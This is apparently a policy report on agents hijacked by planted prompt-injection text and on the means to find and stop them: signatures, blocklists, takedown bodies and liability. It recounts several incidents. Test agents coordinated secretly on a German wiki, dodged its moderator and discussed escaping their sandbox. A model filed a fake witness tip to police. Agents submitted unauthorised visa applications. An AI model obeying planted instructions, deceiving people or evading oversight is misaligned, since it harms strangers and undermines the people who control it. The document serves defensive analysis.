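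OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment systems for agents on the same method. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses. Amazon signs the traffic of all agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service with one key, although it plans separate keys for customers. Until then, a website that blocks Amazon's key blocks every customer, as it would by blocking a shared IP address.

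### A hijacked agent's signature is valid

A signature cannot reveal that a stranger has hijacked an agent, because the agent's software signs every request the same way, whether the bookseller's instructions or the comment about the chess club prompted it. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares checking the signature to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

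Signatures help after somebody notices the abuse. If forty insults appear on a chess forum, the forum's operator can see which service sent them, report them to that service, and block the agent if it has its own identifier. Several forums can also find out that the same agent has been insulting their members, even if its IP address keeps changing.

But in the bookseller's case, the chess players would receive no such signature, because Web Bot Auth applies only to requests to websites and her agent sent the insults by email. The DKIM signature on those emails identifies only her domain and doesn't show that an agent wrote them.

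Some agents visit websites without signing anything. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working in its owner's browser may look exactly like the owner. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to check an agent's signature and its owner's permission, and to set their own limits, such as capping spending or asking the owner for fresh approval before an unusual action. Those limits still apply if a hijacked agent ignores its owner's wishes or hides that it is an agent.

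The working group isn't building a shared reputation system on top of the signatures. At a meeting recorded by the IETF (2025), one participant, Martin Thomson, described the problem the group was trying to solve as one of reputation, but the charter excludes tracking or assigning the reputation of individual bots. The draft also gives website operators no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other. Someone else would have to set up a blocklist, as Rand and Vixie did for email.

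### Identifiers, certificates and registries

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes more detailed identification, with a separate ID for each instance of an agent. An instance is a model working for a particular user with its own memory and tools. If it created other agents to do parts of a task, the ID could link their actions back to it.

The first is a link to a legally responsible person or company, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and disclose it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

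The ID could also carry certificates, which are statements by the owner, the provider or an auditor about what the agent can do and who supervises it. A certificate might say that the agent cannot send email, or that a person approves each purchase. An auditor could also certify after an attack that somebody had hijacked the agent, which would help an innocent owner get off a blocklist. But current tests cannot support a certificate that an agent will resist hijacking.

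The reliability of a certificate also depends on who issues it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. A study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. This may be because untrustworthy websites had the most to gain from being certified.

So far, registries of agents are mainly lists of approved services. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents". To qualify, an agent must generally take its directions from end users, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a more open system, in which each agent's operator would publish a standard description stating the agent's purpose, its keys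 and how many requests to expect from it. Third parties could compile these descriptions into registries, but the proposal leaves them to decide whom to trust.

MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* argues for an identity that follows an agent across every service it uses. Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe let an agent register a domain, pay for it and put a website on it after a person accepts the terms once. MailChannels, which sells protection against email abuse, calls such sites "born clean" because they pass the usual technical checks immediately and have no bad record. It supports AAuth, a proposed standard that would let each company in the chain see who is responsible for the agent and cancel the agent's permission.

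### Would identification expose the owner?

An agent's requests can reveal more about its owner than ordinary browsing does. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a flight that is cheap, suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of this information. If the agent gives the same identifier to airlines, clinics and recruitment sites, those companies could combine their records and work out the rest.

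The Web Bot Auth draft is meant to avoid this by identifying a company or service instead of a person. The August version by Meunier and Major forbade tying a key to an individual, but the next version turned the ban into guidance, according to the changelog in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). Identifying only the company protects its users' privacy but brings back the problem of 999 innocent agents.

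*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) instead proposes that an organisation called an anchor check that an agent's operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company, and then issue a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website can limit how many requests each credential allows, but it cannot recognise an individual agent.

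This protects privacy but makes a blocklist impossible, because there is no identifier to list. The request limits would help against a single hijacked agent but much less against many. If a forum allowed ten posts a day per agent, 10,000 hijacked agents could still publish 100,000 posts a day. Rescorla and Barnes accept this trade-off and say that their early draft has had little security analysis.

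As a compromise, the provider could give each website a different pseudonym for the same account. Websites could not match their records with each other, but each could report abuse to the provider, which would recognise the account. These reports would achieve little unless the provider acted on them.

### Gatekeepers and small operators

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth. It also checks the signatures for the many websites that use its services, and decides which agents to include in its own programme. Agent Community, a website about agents, objects that operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive agents. A researcher whose agent visits a few websites a month could follow every rule and still have too little traffic to qualify. At the IETF meeting, Kevin O'Connor said he expected the protocol to harm the web overall.

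The draft protocol lets anyone publish a key and any website check it without joining Cloudflare's programme. Websites could choose among competing lists, as mail administrators do. But most websites that use the signatures leave the checking to a company that handles their traffic, so many would probably accept that company's list without comparing it with others.

Small operators, such as somebody running OpenClaw on a laptop, may also have no website on which to publish a key. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes that a hosting service publish the public keys of many small operators while each operator keeps its own private key. The service would give every operator a separate web address, so that one operator's abuse would not count against the rest. Singh runs such a service and stands to gain from the idea, but DKIM is a precedent for it, since a few mail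 companies publish the keys for most domains that use DKIM.

An agent may gain nothing by identifying itself honestly. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email that claimed to come from an autonomous agent trying to earn money online. According to the email, captchas, the reputation of its IP address and minimum account ages had stopped the agent from using various websites, but no identity check ever had. The sender added that websites refused the agent whether or not it said it was an AI. Nobody has confirmed these claims, and some readers suspected that a person was behind the email. But if websites do treat honest and disguised agents alike, operators have little reason to sign their agents' requests.

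Websites that let in unknown agents also let in attackers who keep creating new identities. They could allow a new agent to read pages and post a few times a day, then raise the posting limit as it builds up a good record. This would slow down honest newcomers without shutting them out. It would not stop somebody from hijacking an agent that had already earned a high limit.

### Could a rival get an agent listed?

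A competitor could send a blocklist false complaints about a company's agents. Signatures offer limited protection against this, because the draft requires them to cover the website's domain or full web address but not the text the agent sends. A dishonest forum operator could take a genuine signature from a harmless visit, pair it with a fabricated insulting post, and submit both as evidence. To prevent this, the agent's software can also sign a digest, which is a short code calculated from the text. The fabricated post would not match the signed digest.

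A rival could also produce genuine evidence by hijacking the agent. If a wholesaler's competitor planted a comment that made visiting agents insult people, the resulting complaints would be true and their signatures valid. The list would correctly identify an agent doing harm, but the listing would hurt the agent's owner, as the rival intended. A list operator could reduce this danger by treating hijacked agents differently from agents whose owners meant to cause harm, and by taking hijacked agents off the list quickly once they were safe.

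### What a workable list would need

Suppose the comment had made the bookseller's agent post forty insults on a chess forum, and suppose her provider gives each agent its own identifier. A workable blocklist could handle the case like this:

1. The forum's operator sends the list the forty signed posts, with signatures that cover the text.
2. The list's operator looks for independent evidence, such as a complaint from an unrelated website or a post in a decoy forum that no real person uses.
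3. The operator lists the agent for 24 hours, with a code meaning "probably hijacked", and sends the evidence to the provider.
4. Websites that use the list refuse posts and purchases from the agent but still let it read pages.
5. The provider tells the bookseller, who clears the agent's memory, removes any suspicious add-ons and asks for delisting.
6. The list's operator removes the agent immediately the first time. If it is soon back on the list, a person reviews the case before removing it again.

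Waiting for independent evidence before listing an agent prevents some mistakes but gives attackers more time. An attacker who hijacks 500 agents a day would have about 1,000 unlisted agents at any time if listing took two days, and about 250 if it took 12 hours. One solution is to let websites slow an agent down after the first credible report and block it only after the second.

Entries should expire quickly because a hijacking may end when the agent finishes its task. If an agent is hijacked for one day but listed for 30, websites turn it away for 29 days after it has stopped being a threat. If the planted instructions remain in the agent's memory, new complaints can renew the entry. The provider's own records also have to stay current. Singh recommends that websites refresh their copies of keys every few minutes so that a cancelled key stops working quickly.

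Appeals would be harder than for mail servers. An administrator could close an open relay and let anyone test it, but no test can show that an agent will resist the next planted comment. The list's operator would have to accept weaker evidence, such as the provider's records of what the agent read before it posted. Those records may contain the bookseller's private business, so an auditor could examine them and report only whether a stranger's text had prompted the insults. The deadlines that Lewis and Sergeant set for mail blocklists would be too slow for a 24-hour entry, because the owner of a wrongly listed agent would need an answer within hours.

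Letting listed agents read pages would keep them useful to their owners, but it would not stop attacks through malicious web addresses like those in Zalewski's experiment. Websites could refuse listed agents' requests for such addresses and still serve those agents ordinary pages.

The list would also fail if a provider gave an agent a new identifier whenever its owner reinstalled it, so providers would have to carry the agent's record over. If a provider refused, websites could limit the number of posts from all its agents, which would inconvenience innocent owners less than a complete block.

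Even a perfect list of hijacked agents would not remove the comment from the wholesaler's page, where the next agent could read it. A second list could name pages that contain planted instructions, and providers could check it before their agents opened a page. Attackers could easily move the text elsewhere, but blocking a page, unlike blocking an agent, would not cut off the agent's owner. It could still hurt the wholesaler, who would lose visits until somebody deleted the stranger's comment.

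## Who could find hijacked agents and shut them off?

A website that blocks the bookseller's agent leaves it running, and the agent can go on posting elsewhere. To stop it, somebody has to work out whose agent it is and reach a person who can switch it off. Take again the case in which her agent posts forty insults on a chess forum, and suppose that she rents the agent from a vendor, a company that sells a finished agent and buys the use of the model from a model provider. The trail from the forum to the agent would look like this:

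1. The forum's operator sees the insults. The forum's log gives the time, text and IP address of each one, and a signature if the vendor signs its agents' requests.
2. A signature leads straight to the vendor. Without one, the operator looks up the IP address in a public register and finds the hosting company whose machines the vendor rents.
3. The hosting company knows which customer was using that address and forwards the complaint to the vendor.
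4. The vendor searches its records for posts to the forum at those times and finds the bookseller's account.
5. The vendor checks what the agent had read before it posted, and finds the comment.
6. The vendor pauses the agent and tells the bookseller.

Nobody knows this is a hijacking until the fifth step. The forum's operator can recognise abuse, but the log would look the same if the bookseller had ordered the insults herself. Only the vendor and the model provider have both the comment and the insults in their records.

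The forum also has to pass the report to the hosting company, which has to pass it to the vendor, which has to pass it to the bookseller. If each handover works 80% of the time, only about half of reports reach the bookseller.

If the agent runs on the bookseller's own laptop, the IP address leads to her internet provider. The internet provider will normally disclose her name only to the police or a court, but it may forward her a warning. Sending the insults to the likely model providers could be quicker. The model wrote every word of them, so a model provider that keeps transcripts can search for the exact text. This fails if the model provider has agreed not to keep that customer's transcripts, or if the model runs on the laptop.

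### What each company can see and cut

| Who | What they can see | What they can cut | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text going into the model and the replies | A request, an account or a vendor's whole service | Programs the attacker has already installed on the owner's computer |
| Agent vendor | Each owner's tasks and every tool the agent used | One agent, or one of its tools | Other vendors' agents that read the same comment |
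| Add-on registry | Who published an add-on and how often people downloaded it | Further downloads | Copies already on owners' machines |
| Hosting company | Which customer rents a machine or publishes a page | The machine or the page | Agents that have already read the page |
| Internet provider | Which customer has an address and which sites they connect to | The customer's connection | Agents on other networks |
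| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Domains, servers and accounts within its jurisdiction | Anything in a country that ignores its orders |

The vendor can usually act most precisely. It can remove the agent's ability to post while letting it continue comparing delivery terms. A model provider may know the vendor only as one large customer, so cutting off the account would stop every agent the vendor runs. Some providers let vendors attach a code for the individual user to each request. If the vendor does this, the provider can block one user's requests without cutting off the whole account.

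Hosting companies could find hijacked agents that nobody has complained about. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher controlled an agent by editing an online document that the agent kept consulting. If thousands of agents returned to one such document for instructions, its host could turn the page into a sinkhole by deleting the instructions, leaving the page up and recording which addresses came back.

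Most web traffic is now encrypted, so internet providers see less than they did in the days of spam from home computers. A provider can tell that the bookseller's laptop connected to a chess forum but cannot read the posts.

### The German wiki and the Philadelphia police

Two cases from 2026, neither involving a hijacking by an outsider, give some idea of how long detection and reporting can take. In each case, the agents belonged to the company that had made the models, so that company held all the records and could stop the agents without anyone's permission.

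DseWiki, a German programming wiki, had received about 20 edits in the ten years before spring 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on web research discovered that they could edit it and used it to pass each other answers. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates. The agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Three days into that week they noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started saving copies under names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

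Counts of the edits range from 15,000 to 18,000. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that the agents made them over three months, but according to Willison's dates, the agents used this wiki for less than six weeks.

The moderator recognised the abuse after nine days, and could delete pages but not stop the agents. The wiki's log contained clues to who owned the agents, but no proof. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Microsoft could have matched the IP addresses behind those edits to a customer, but a wiki moderator cannot. The agents also gave themselves 3,700 different names, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports. Many of the names referred to OpenAI, but they don't prove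 who owned the agents, because anyone can use a name like "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. The researchers who investigated the wiki concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. If so, the public heard nothing about it for more than ten weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had found out. The investigation began only because two outside researchers went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used.

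How OpenAI classified the incident may explain part of the silence. According to SiliconANGLE, the company treated its agents' attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the day after, but regarded the wiki as another example of misalignment, meaning that a model doesn't do what people intended. It had no standard for reporting such cases. On 16 September it published a voluntary one, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports.

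In Philadelphia the delay came earlier, in noticing the incident. On 18 July Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a city police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, posing as a witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

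According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip after 72 days, on 28 September, while reviewing old test records. It stopped the test that day and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had reviewed its cybersecurity tests first and left tests like this one, which it considered less risky, until last.

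The same review also found that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public US State Department form, one in May and the rest in August. The department learned of them on 8 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company notified every agency involved and that the real-world impact was minimal.

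The wiki's moderator noticed within days, and most of the delay came after that. The police had the evidence in their own records for 81 days without knowing it, and telling them on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. A reporting duty would therefore have helped much more in the wiki case than in the police case.

Hijacked agents would probably be harder to find, because several companies would hold parts of the evidence and the hijacked sessions would be mixed in with millions of legitimate ones. Searching on that scale is possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests, and notified the parties affected. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and an internet connection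 stands out in a test that is supposed to have none.

Anthropic has since added an automatic cut-off to its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier could not work the same way for the bookseller's agent, which is supposed to be online.

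### A switch that botnets lacked

A hijacked agent that uses a hosted model has to send the provider a request before each step, so the provider can stop it by refusing the next one. The provider needs no court order, because its terms of service already let it suspend accounts. Nobody could stop Conficker or Mirai this way, because infected devices such as cameras can carry out their orders without anyone's approval.

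Suppose an attacker controls 15,000 agents, of which 60% use one provider's model, 25% use other hosted models and 15% use models that their owners have downloaded. If the largest provider shuts off the agents using its model, 6,000 remain. If it also tells the other providers what to look for and they shut off theirs, the 2,250 that use downloaded models remain.

Those last 2,250 agents run on open-weight models, which their developers have published for anyone to download. No provider sees their requests.

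Stolen keys also make a provider's shutoff less effective. The provider still sees the requests, but under an innocent customer's name. Cancelling the key stops the attackers only until they get another stolen key, and it also stops the customer's own agents.

Owners can also switch models. Many agent products work with several providers, and some switch automatically when one stops responding. The planted instructions may be stored in the agent's memory, which is part of the agent's software, not the model. If a provider cuts off a hijacked agent, the agent may therefore move to a competitor that doesn't know about the hijacking and keep following the same instructions. If the attacker used the agent to install an ordinary program, as in HalluSquatting, that program keeps working without any model.

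AI providers have mainly cut off their own abusive customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024.

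In a case that became public in January 2025, Microsoft went to court against a group that had stolen customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to them, along with software for generating harmful images. Microsoft could cancel the keys itself, but it needed a federal court in Virginia to let it seize the website behind the scheme. The seizure also gave it evidence about the people involved. A month later it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

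These accounts belonged to attackers, or attackers had stolen the keys to them. None of these actions dealt with an agent that a stranger had hijacked from its owner by planting text.

The police may get involved too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Providers can evidently connect a conversation to a person when they think it is serious enough. If the comment had made the bookseller's agent write threats instead of insults, the threats would have come from the bookseller's account. The provider would have to check what the agent had read before giving anyone her name.

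### What the mail industry advises

The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) has more experience of this kind of abuse than any other organisation. Its members include internet providers, mail companies, hosting companies and security vendors. In March 2026 it answered NIST's request for information with its *Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

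M3AAWG recommends giving every agent its own identity, permissions limited to its job, and credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically. A vendor could then disable one agent without affecting the rest. M3AAWG also recommends circuit breakers that immediately cut an agent's access to critical services, and automatic alerts when an agent fails at too many actions, uses unexpected amounts of computing or accesses restricted data.

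The bookseller's agent would have set off none of those three alarms, because it succeeded at every post, used very little computing and opened nothing confidential. M3AAWG also suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, which might have caught forty posts to a site the agent had never used. However, M3AAWG warns against severe automatic action when behaviour is unusual but harmless, and the posts could have had an innocent explanation, such as the bookseller having just discovered a forum for book collectors.

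Each agent should have a designated owner who approves its deployment, reviews the alerts and decides what to do when a circuit breaker trips. A large company then knows whom to call if something goes wrong at night, but in the bookshop the agent's owner is the bookseller, who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

The advice on records would help her most. M3AAWG recommends logging what triggered each decision an agent made, what context it considered, what it did and what happened as a result. It also recommends keeping copies on another system, in a form that reveals tampering. With such a log, the vendor could show within minutes that a stranger's comment led to the insults.

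M3AAWG also wants NIST to draw up a framework for reporting incidents, with severity levels, thresholds for internal notification and reviews afterwards. Formal reports would be necessary only for serious incidents in regulated or safety-critical work, so a bookshop would not have to file one. M3AAWG does not recommend that companies share their reports with each other, which is strange for a group whose members have fought abuse together for two decades. Sharing matters a great deal for hijacked agents, because the vendor that finds the comment can otherwise protect only its own customers.

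### Who shares reports now

Several bodies already pass on information about attacks, though none covers the whole trail from a forum to an agent's owner.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The biggest model providers could use this agreement to warn each other about a planted text. A small agent vendor, an add-on registry or the operator of a chess forum is not a party to it.

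In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems to the agency and what to include. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and hospitals have had such centers for years. The AI center was meant for critical infrastructure, so it would cover a hijacked agent at a power company but probably not the bookseller's.

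Most countries also have a national response team that takes reports of hacked machines and passes them to the networks those machines are on. These teams already know whom to call at hosting companies and internet providers. If they also had contacts at agent vendors, they would be the most useful of the existing bodies to a victim who has only an IP address.

Governments have begun to demand reports from AI companies. After Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company, but it named no penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two in the worst cases. OpenAI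 sent the office a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents is neither. Minor abuse, such as forty insults on a chess forum, would be even less likely to qualify.

Public registers record cases after the fact, sometimes inaccurately. The OECD's automated incident monitor has two entries for the wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts their start in May 2023. A vendor that searched its logs for either date would not find the events.

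### What an agent takedown would need

A body is still needed to take reports from any victim, find the companies that can act on them, and follow each case until the owner has a clean agent again. A new organisation could do this, or an existing one could take it on.

It would first need a list of contacts, with someone on duty at every large model provider, agent vendor, add-on registry and hosting company. Mail administrators have had a convention since 1997 that complaints about a domain go to its "abuse" address. Victims of agents have to know what caused the problem before they can tell where to report it. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for instance, covers technical flaws in OpenAI's own products, while reports about a model's behaviour go elsewhere. A forum's operator cannot tell whether forty insults come from a flaw, a misbehaving model or a rude customer, and should not have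 to decide before reporting them.

Reports also need a common format, so that software can sort them and match those about the same attack. Mail companies have had one since 2010, which attaches the offending message to the complaint. For agents, the victim would supply:

- the exact time of each action, with the time zone
- the full text of each post, message or request
- the IP address, and the signature if there is one
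- whether the abuse is still going on

The vendor would add the planted text, where the agent found it, and what the agent did next. Other companies need only the text and its location to protect their own customers, so the vendor doesn't have to share the bookseller's supplier list or correspondence.

For hosted agents, the body would need little legal authority. Vendors and model providers can already suspend an agent under their contracts, so they could promise to answer urgent reports within, say, four hours. Courts would still have to deal with hosts that refuse to cooperate and with agents on private machines. Police could in principle copy the Emotet operation and use the attacker's own channel to send hijacked agents an instruction to stop. A judge should have to approve this, since police would be taking control of strangers' agents that the attacker had already hijacked. The instruction's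 effect would also be less predictable than a removal program's, because different models may respond differently to the same instruction.

If a host ignores the body's reports, somebody has to decide when to go public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which governs how the company reports flaws in other people's software, allows disclosure without the software maker's consent when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the maker doesn't respond. Those exceptions would suit this purpose too.

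Owners need a warning and a way to clean up. The warning has to reach the bookseller by a route her agent doesn't handle, such as a phone call, because a hijacked agent that answers her email could delete the warning. She would then have to clean up the agent's memory and add-ons, change the passwords it could use, and check her computer for unfamiliar programs. The vendor could do most of this for her. It should also give her a list of everything the agent did while it was hijacked, so she can apologise to the chess players and warn anyone who received something more harmful than an insult.

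The main danger of speeding up this process is wrongful shut-offs. Suppose 20,000 agents have read the comment and 1,000 have obeyed it. Pausing every agent that read it would stop 19 unhijacked agents for each hijacked one. Vendors could instead delete the comment from the memory of all 20,000, with little disruption, and block posting and sending only for the 1,000 whose logs show that they acted on it. They would shut an agent off completely only if it kept finding ways around the block.

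Even a brief pause can do damage if it comes halfway through a payment or a hospital's drug order. Owners of agents that handle such tasks should be able to name in advance a person who takes over when the agent stops. For other owners' agents, a pause could end automatically after 24 hours unless a vendor employee has reviewed the evidence and renewed the pause.

Vendors would be harder to fool with false complaints than blocklist operators, because they can check each complaint against their own records before acting. A government or a large company might still try to use the body against agents whose posts it dislikes. The body should therefore handle only cases in which the logs show a stranger's instructions, and publish how many agents it has had paused, at whose request, and how many turned out not to be hijacked.

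## Who has a reason to secure an agent that harms only strangers?

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody hijacks the bookseller's agent, and that a $5-a-year safeguard would prevent it. A hijacking costs her $50 in time and goodwill, and costs strangers $1,000 in total. On average, the safeguard saves her $1 a year and saves strangers $20. It is worth having, since it prevents $21 of harm for $5. But the bookseller would spend $5 to save $1, so she won't buy it if she considers only her own costs.

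She would buy it if going without it cost her over $4 a year more than it does now. The table shows how different kinds of pressure could add to her costs. All the numbers are invented.

| Pressure on the owner | Example | What the safeguard saves her per year | Worth $5 to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $1 | No |
| Refusal by receivers | Each hijacking leads to a block that costs her $300 in lost business | $7 | Yes |
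| Liability | Victims recover all their losses from her | $21 | Yes |
| Liability | Victims recover a tenth of their losses | $3 | No |
| Regulation | A $500 fine for lacking the safeguard, with a 1% chance of inspection | $6 | Yes |
| Provider's terms | The provider refuses agents without the safeguard, and switching provider costs her $10 | $11 | Yes |
| Provider's terms | The same, but switching costs her $2 | $3 | No |

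Liability changes the bookseller's decision only if she expects to pay more than a fifth of the strangers' losses. If forty chess players lose $25 each, few will sue. Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits, but the regulator has to know which safeguard works, and that may change every few months. A provider that imposes strict terms before its competitors do may lose customers to them, so it faces much the same problem as the bookseller.

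Pressure can also be too strong. If a block cost her $3,000, she would pay up to $61 a year for a safeguard that prevents only $21 of harm, or she might give up a useful agent.

### Should the companies in between pay?

Lawyers had this argument about internet providers twenty years ago. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued that American internet providers should be partly liable when their customers spread viruses or let attackers take over their computers. Their reasoning went like this:

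1. The law can seldom reach the attackers. They are hard to trace, and few could pay for the damage that a large virus does.
2. Private contracts don't fill the gap. Internet providers could agree to compensate each other for attacks from their networks, but so many companies would have to keep revising such complicated agreements that they would always be out of date.
3. Internet providers can do something about the attacks. They can compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, as banks do to detect card theft, and then phone the customer or slow the connection.
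4. Liability would make riskier services more expensive, so fewer people would use them. Lichtman and Posner gave this point less weight, because new internet users also benefit other people, and liability ignores those benefits.

Suing thousands of careless owners of infected computers one by one would cost more than it recovered, even though they are easy to find and can usually pay for their small share of the damage. A victim could instead sue a single internet provider. Lichtman and Posner would still hold owners partly responsible, to give them a reason to take care.

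The third step is stronger for agents than it was for infected computers. A model provider can see the planted comment and the command that follows it, while an internet provider would see only unusual traffic. Protection may also cost a provider less than the bookseller's $5 per agent. If a filter costs $2 million a year to run and covers a million agents, it would cost $2 per agent.

The usual objection to liability is that it would make companies too strict with their customers. Neal Katyal, whom Lichtman and Posner quote, warned that an internet provider gains little from a risky customer and would quickly drop her. For instance, a provider that makes $2 a year from a customer and expects to pay $3 in damages because of her would do better without her, even if the service is worth $200 to her. Lichtman and Posner point out that the provider could raise its price instead. They also argue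 that viruses drive people offline, including careful users. If society wants more people online, they argue, governments should subsidise access, just as a city may give restaurants tax breaks without exempting them from health inspections.

These replies address the concern about lost customers better than the concern about lost messages. A liable model provider would probably keep the bookseller as a customer and block any action that looked risky. If it wrongly blocked her invitation to a chess club, it would lose almost nothing, and she might never find out.

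Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objected to the whole idea. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, he argued that liability would shift responsibility from the edge of the network to its center and make the internet "sclerotic". EFF agreed and expected internet providers to protect themselves in ways that harm their customers' privacy and freedom. In *How to regulate the Net?*, Harper (2005) added that it is wrong to hold people accountable for acts they did not plan, commit or take part in. But the law sometimes does this. Lichtman and Posner's examples include employers whose staff cause accidents and bars whose customers drive home drunk.

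Lichtman and Posner accept that some harms are too small to justify liability. A telephone company could detect crank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns, but this would invade privacy and disrupt many legitimate calls. A hijacked agent that sends forty insults to a chess club does much the same harm as a crank caller, whereas one that breaks into a hospital's server does far more. Limiting liability to serious harm would therefore avoid much of the over-blocking, but it would leave the chess players without a remedy.

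Liability would also burden small companies more than large ones. A monitoring team that costs $1 million a year adds $1 per customer for a provider with a million customers and $100 for one with 10,000. Small agent vendors might have to close even if their agents were no riskier than anyone else's.

### Did internet providers' choices matter?

Making internet providers liable would achieve little if they had no real influence over infections. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, examined whether providers have such influence, using 138 million IP addresses recorded by a spam trap from 2005 to 2008. They treated the addresses as a rough measure of infected computers and matched them to 200 providers in 40 countries.

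Providers of similar size typically differed about a hundredfold in the number of infected machines on their networks. Even within one country, where providers faced the same laws and similar market conditions, the difference was often more than tenfold. Of the 50 providers with the most infected machines per customer, 28 were the same in all four years, which suggests lasting causes rather than bad luck.

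Those causes may not all be providers' choices. Some providers may have had more careless customers, and some seemed to have fewer infections than they did because they blocked port 25, which kept infected machines from reaching the trap. Van Eeten and colleagues had no data on what each provider did about infections. But they had earlier found that one large provider, with over four million customers, contacted only about 1,000 of them a month. If 1% of its customers had infected machines, that would be 40,000, so providers had room to do more.

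Ten internet providers accounted for about 30% of the world's spam-sending addresses, and fifty accounted for more than half. Governments could therefore have covered much of the problem by dealing with a few dozen well-known companies. Large providers also had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, perhaps because they had automated their response. It was hardly practical for receivers to block the largest providers, but this did not make those providers more careless on average.

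The evidence that government policy helped is weaker. Countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international agreement to cooperate against spam, had 12% fewer infections in a simple comparison. But when the researchers controlled for other factors, the direction of the effect depended on which factors they included.

### What the law requires now

Computer-crime laws mostly punish people who act deliberately. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly send code and intentionally cause damage with it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires offenders to know that their access is unauthorised. If a stranger uses the bookseller's agent to break into a server, the crime is the stranger's and not the bookseller's, because she neither intended the break-in nor knew about it. The same normally applies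 to the vendor and the model provider.

Companies can also sue under the American act. Amazon used it in November 2025 to sue the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Comet from those accounts because Amazon had not authorised it, even though the customers had. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. Perplexity knew what Comet was doing, so the case is of little help to someone suing a vendor that did not know about a hijacking.

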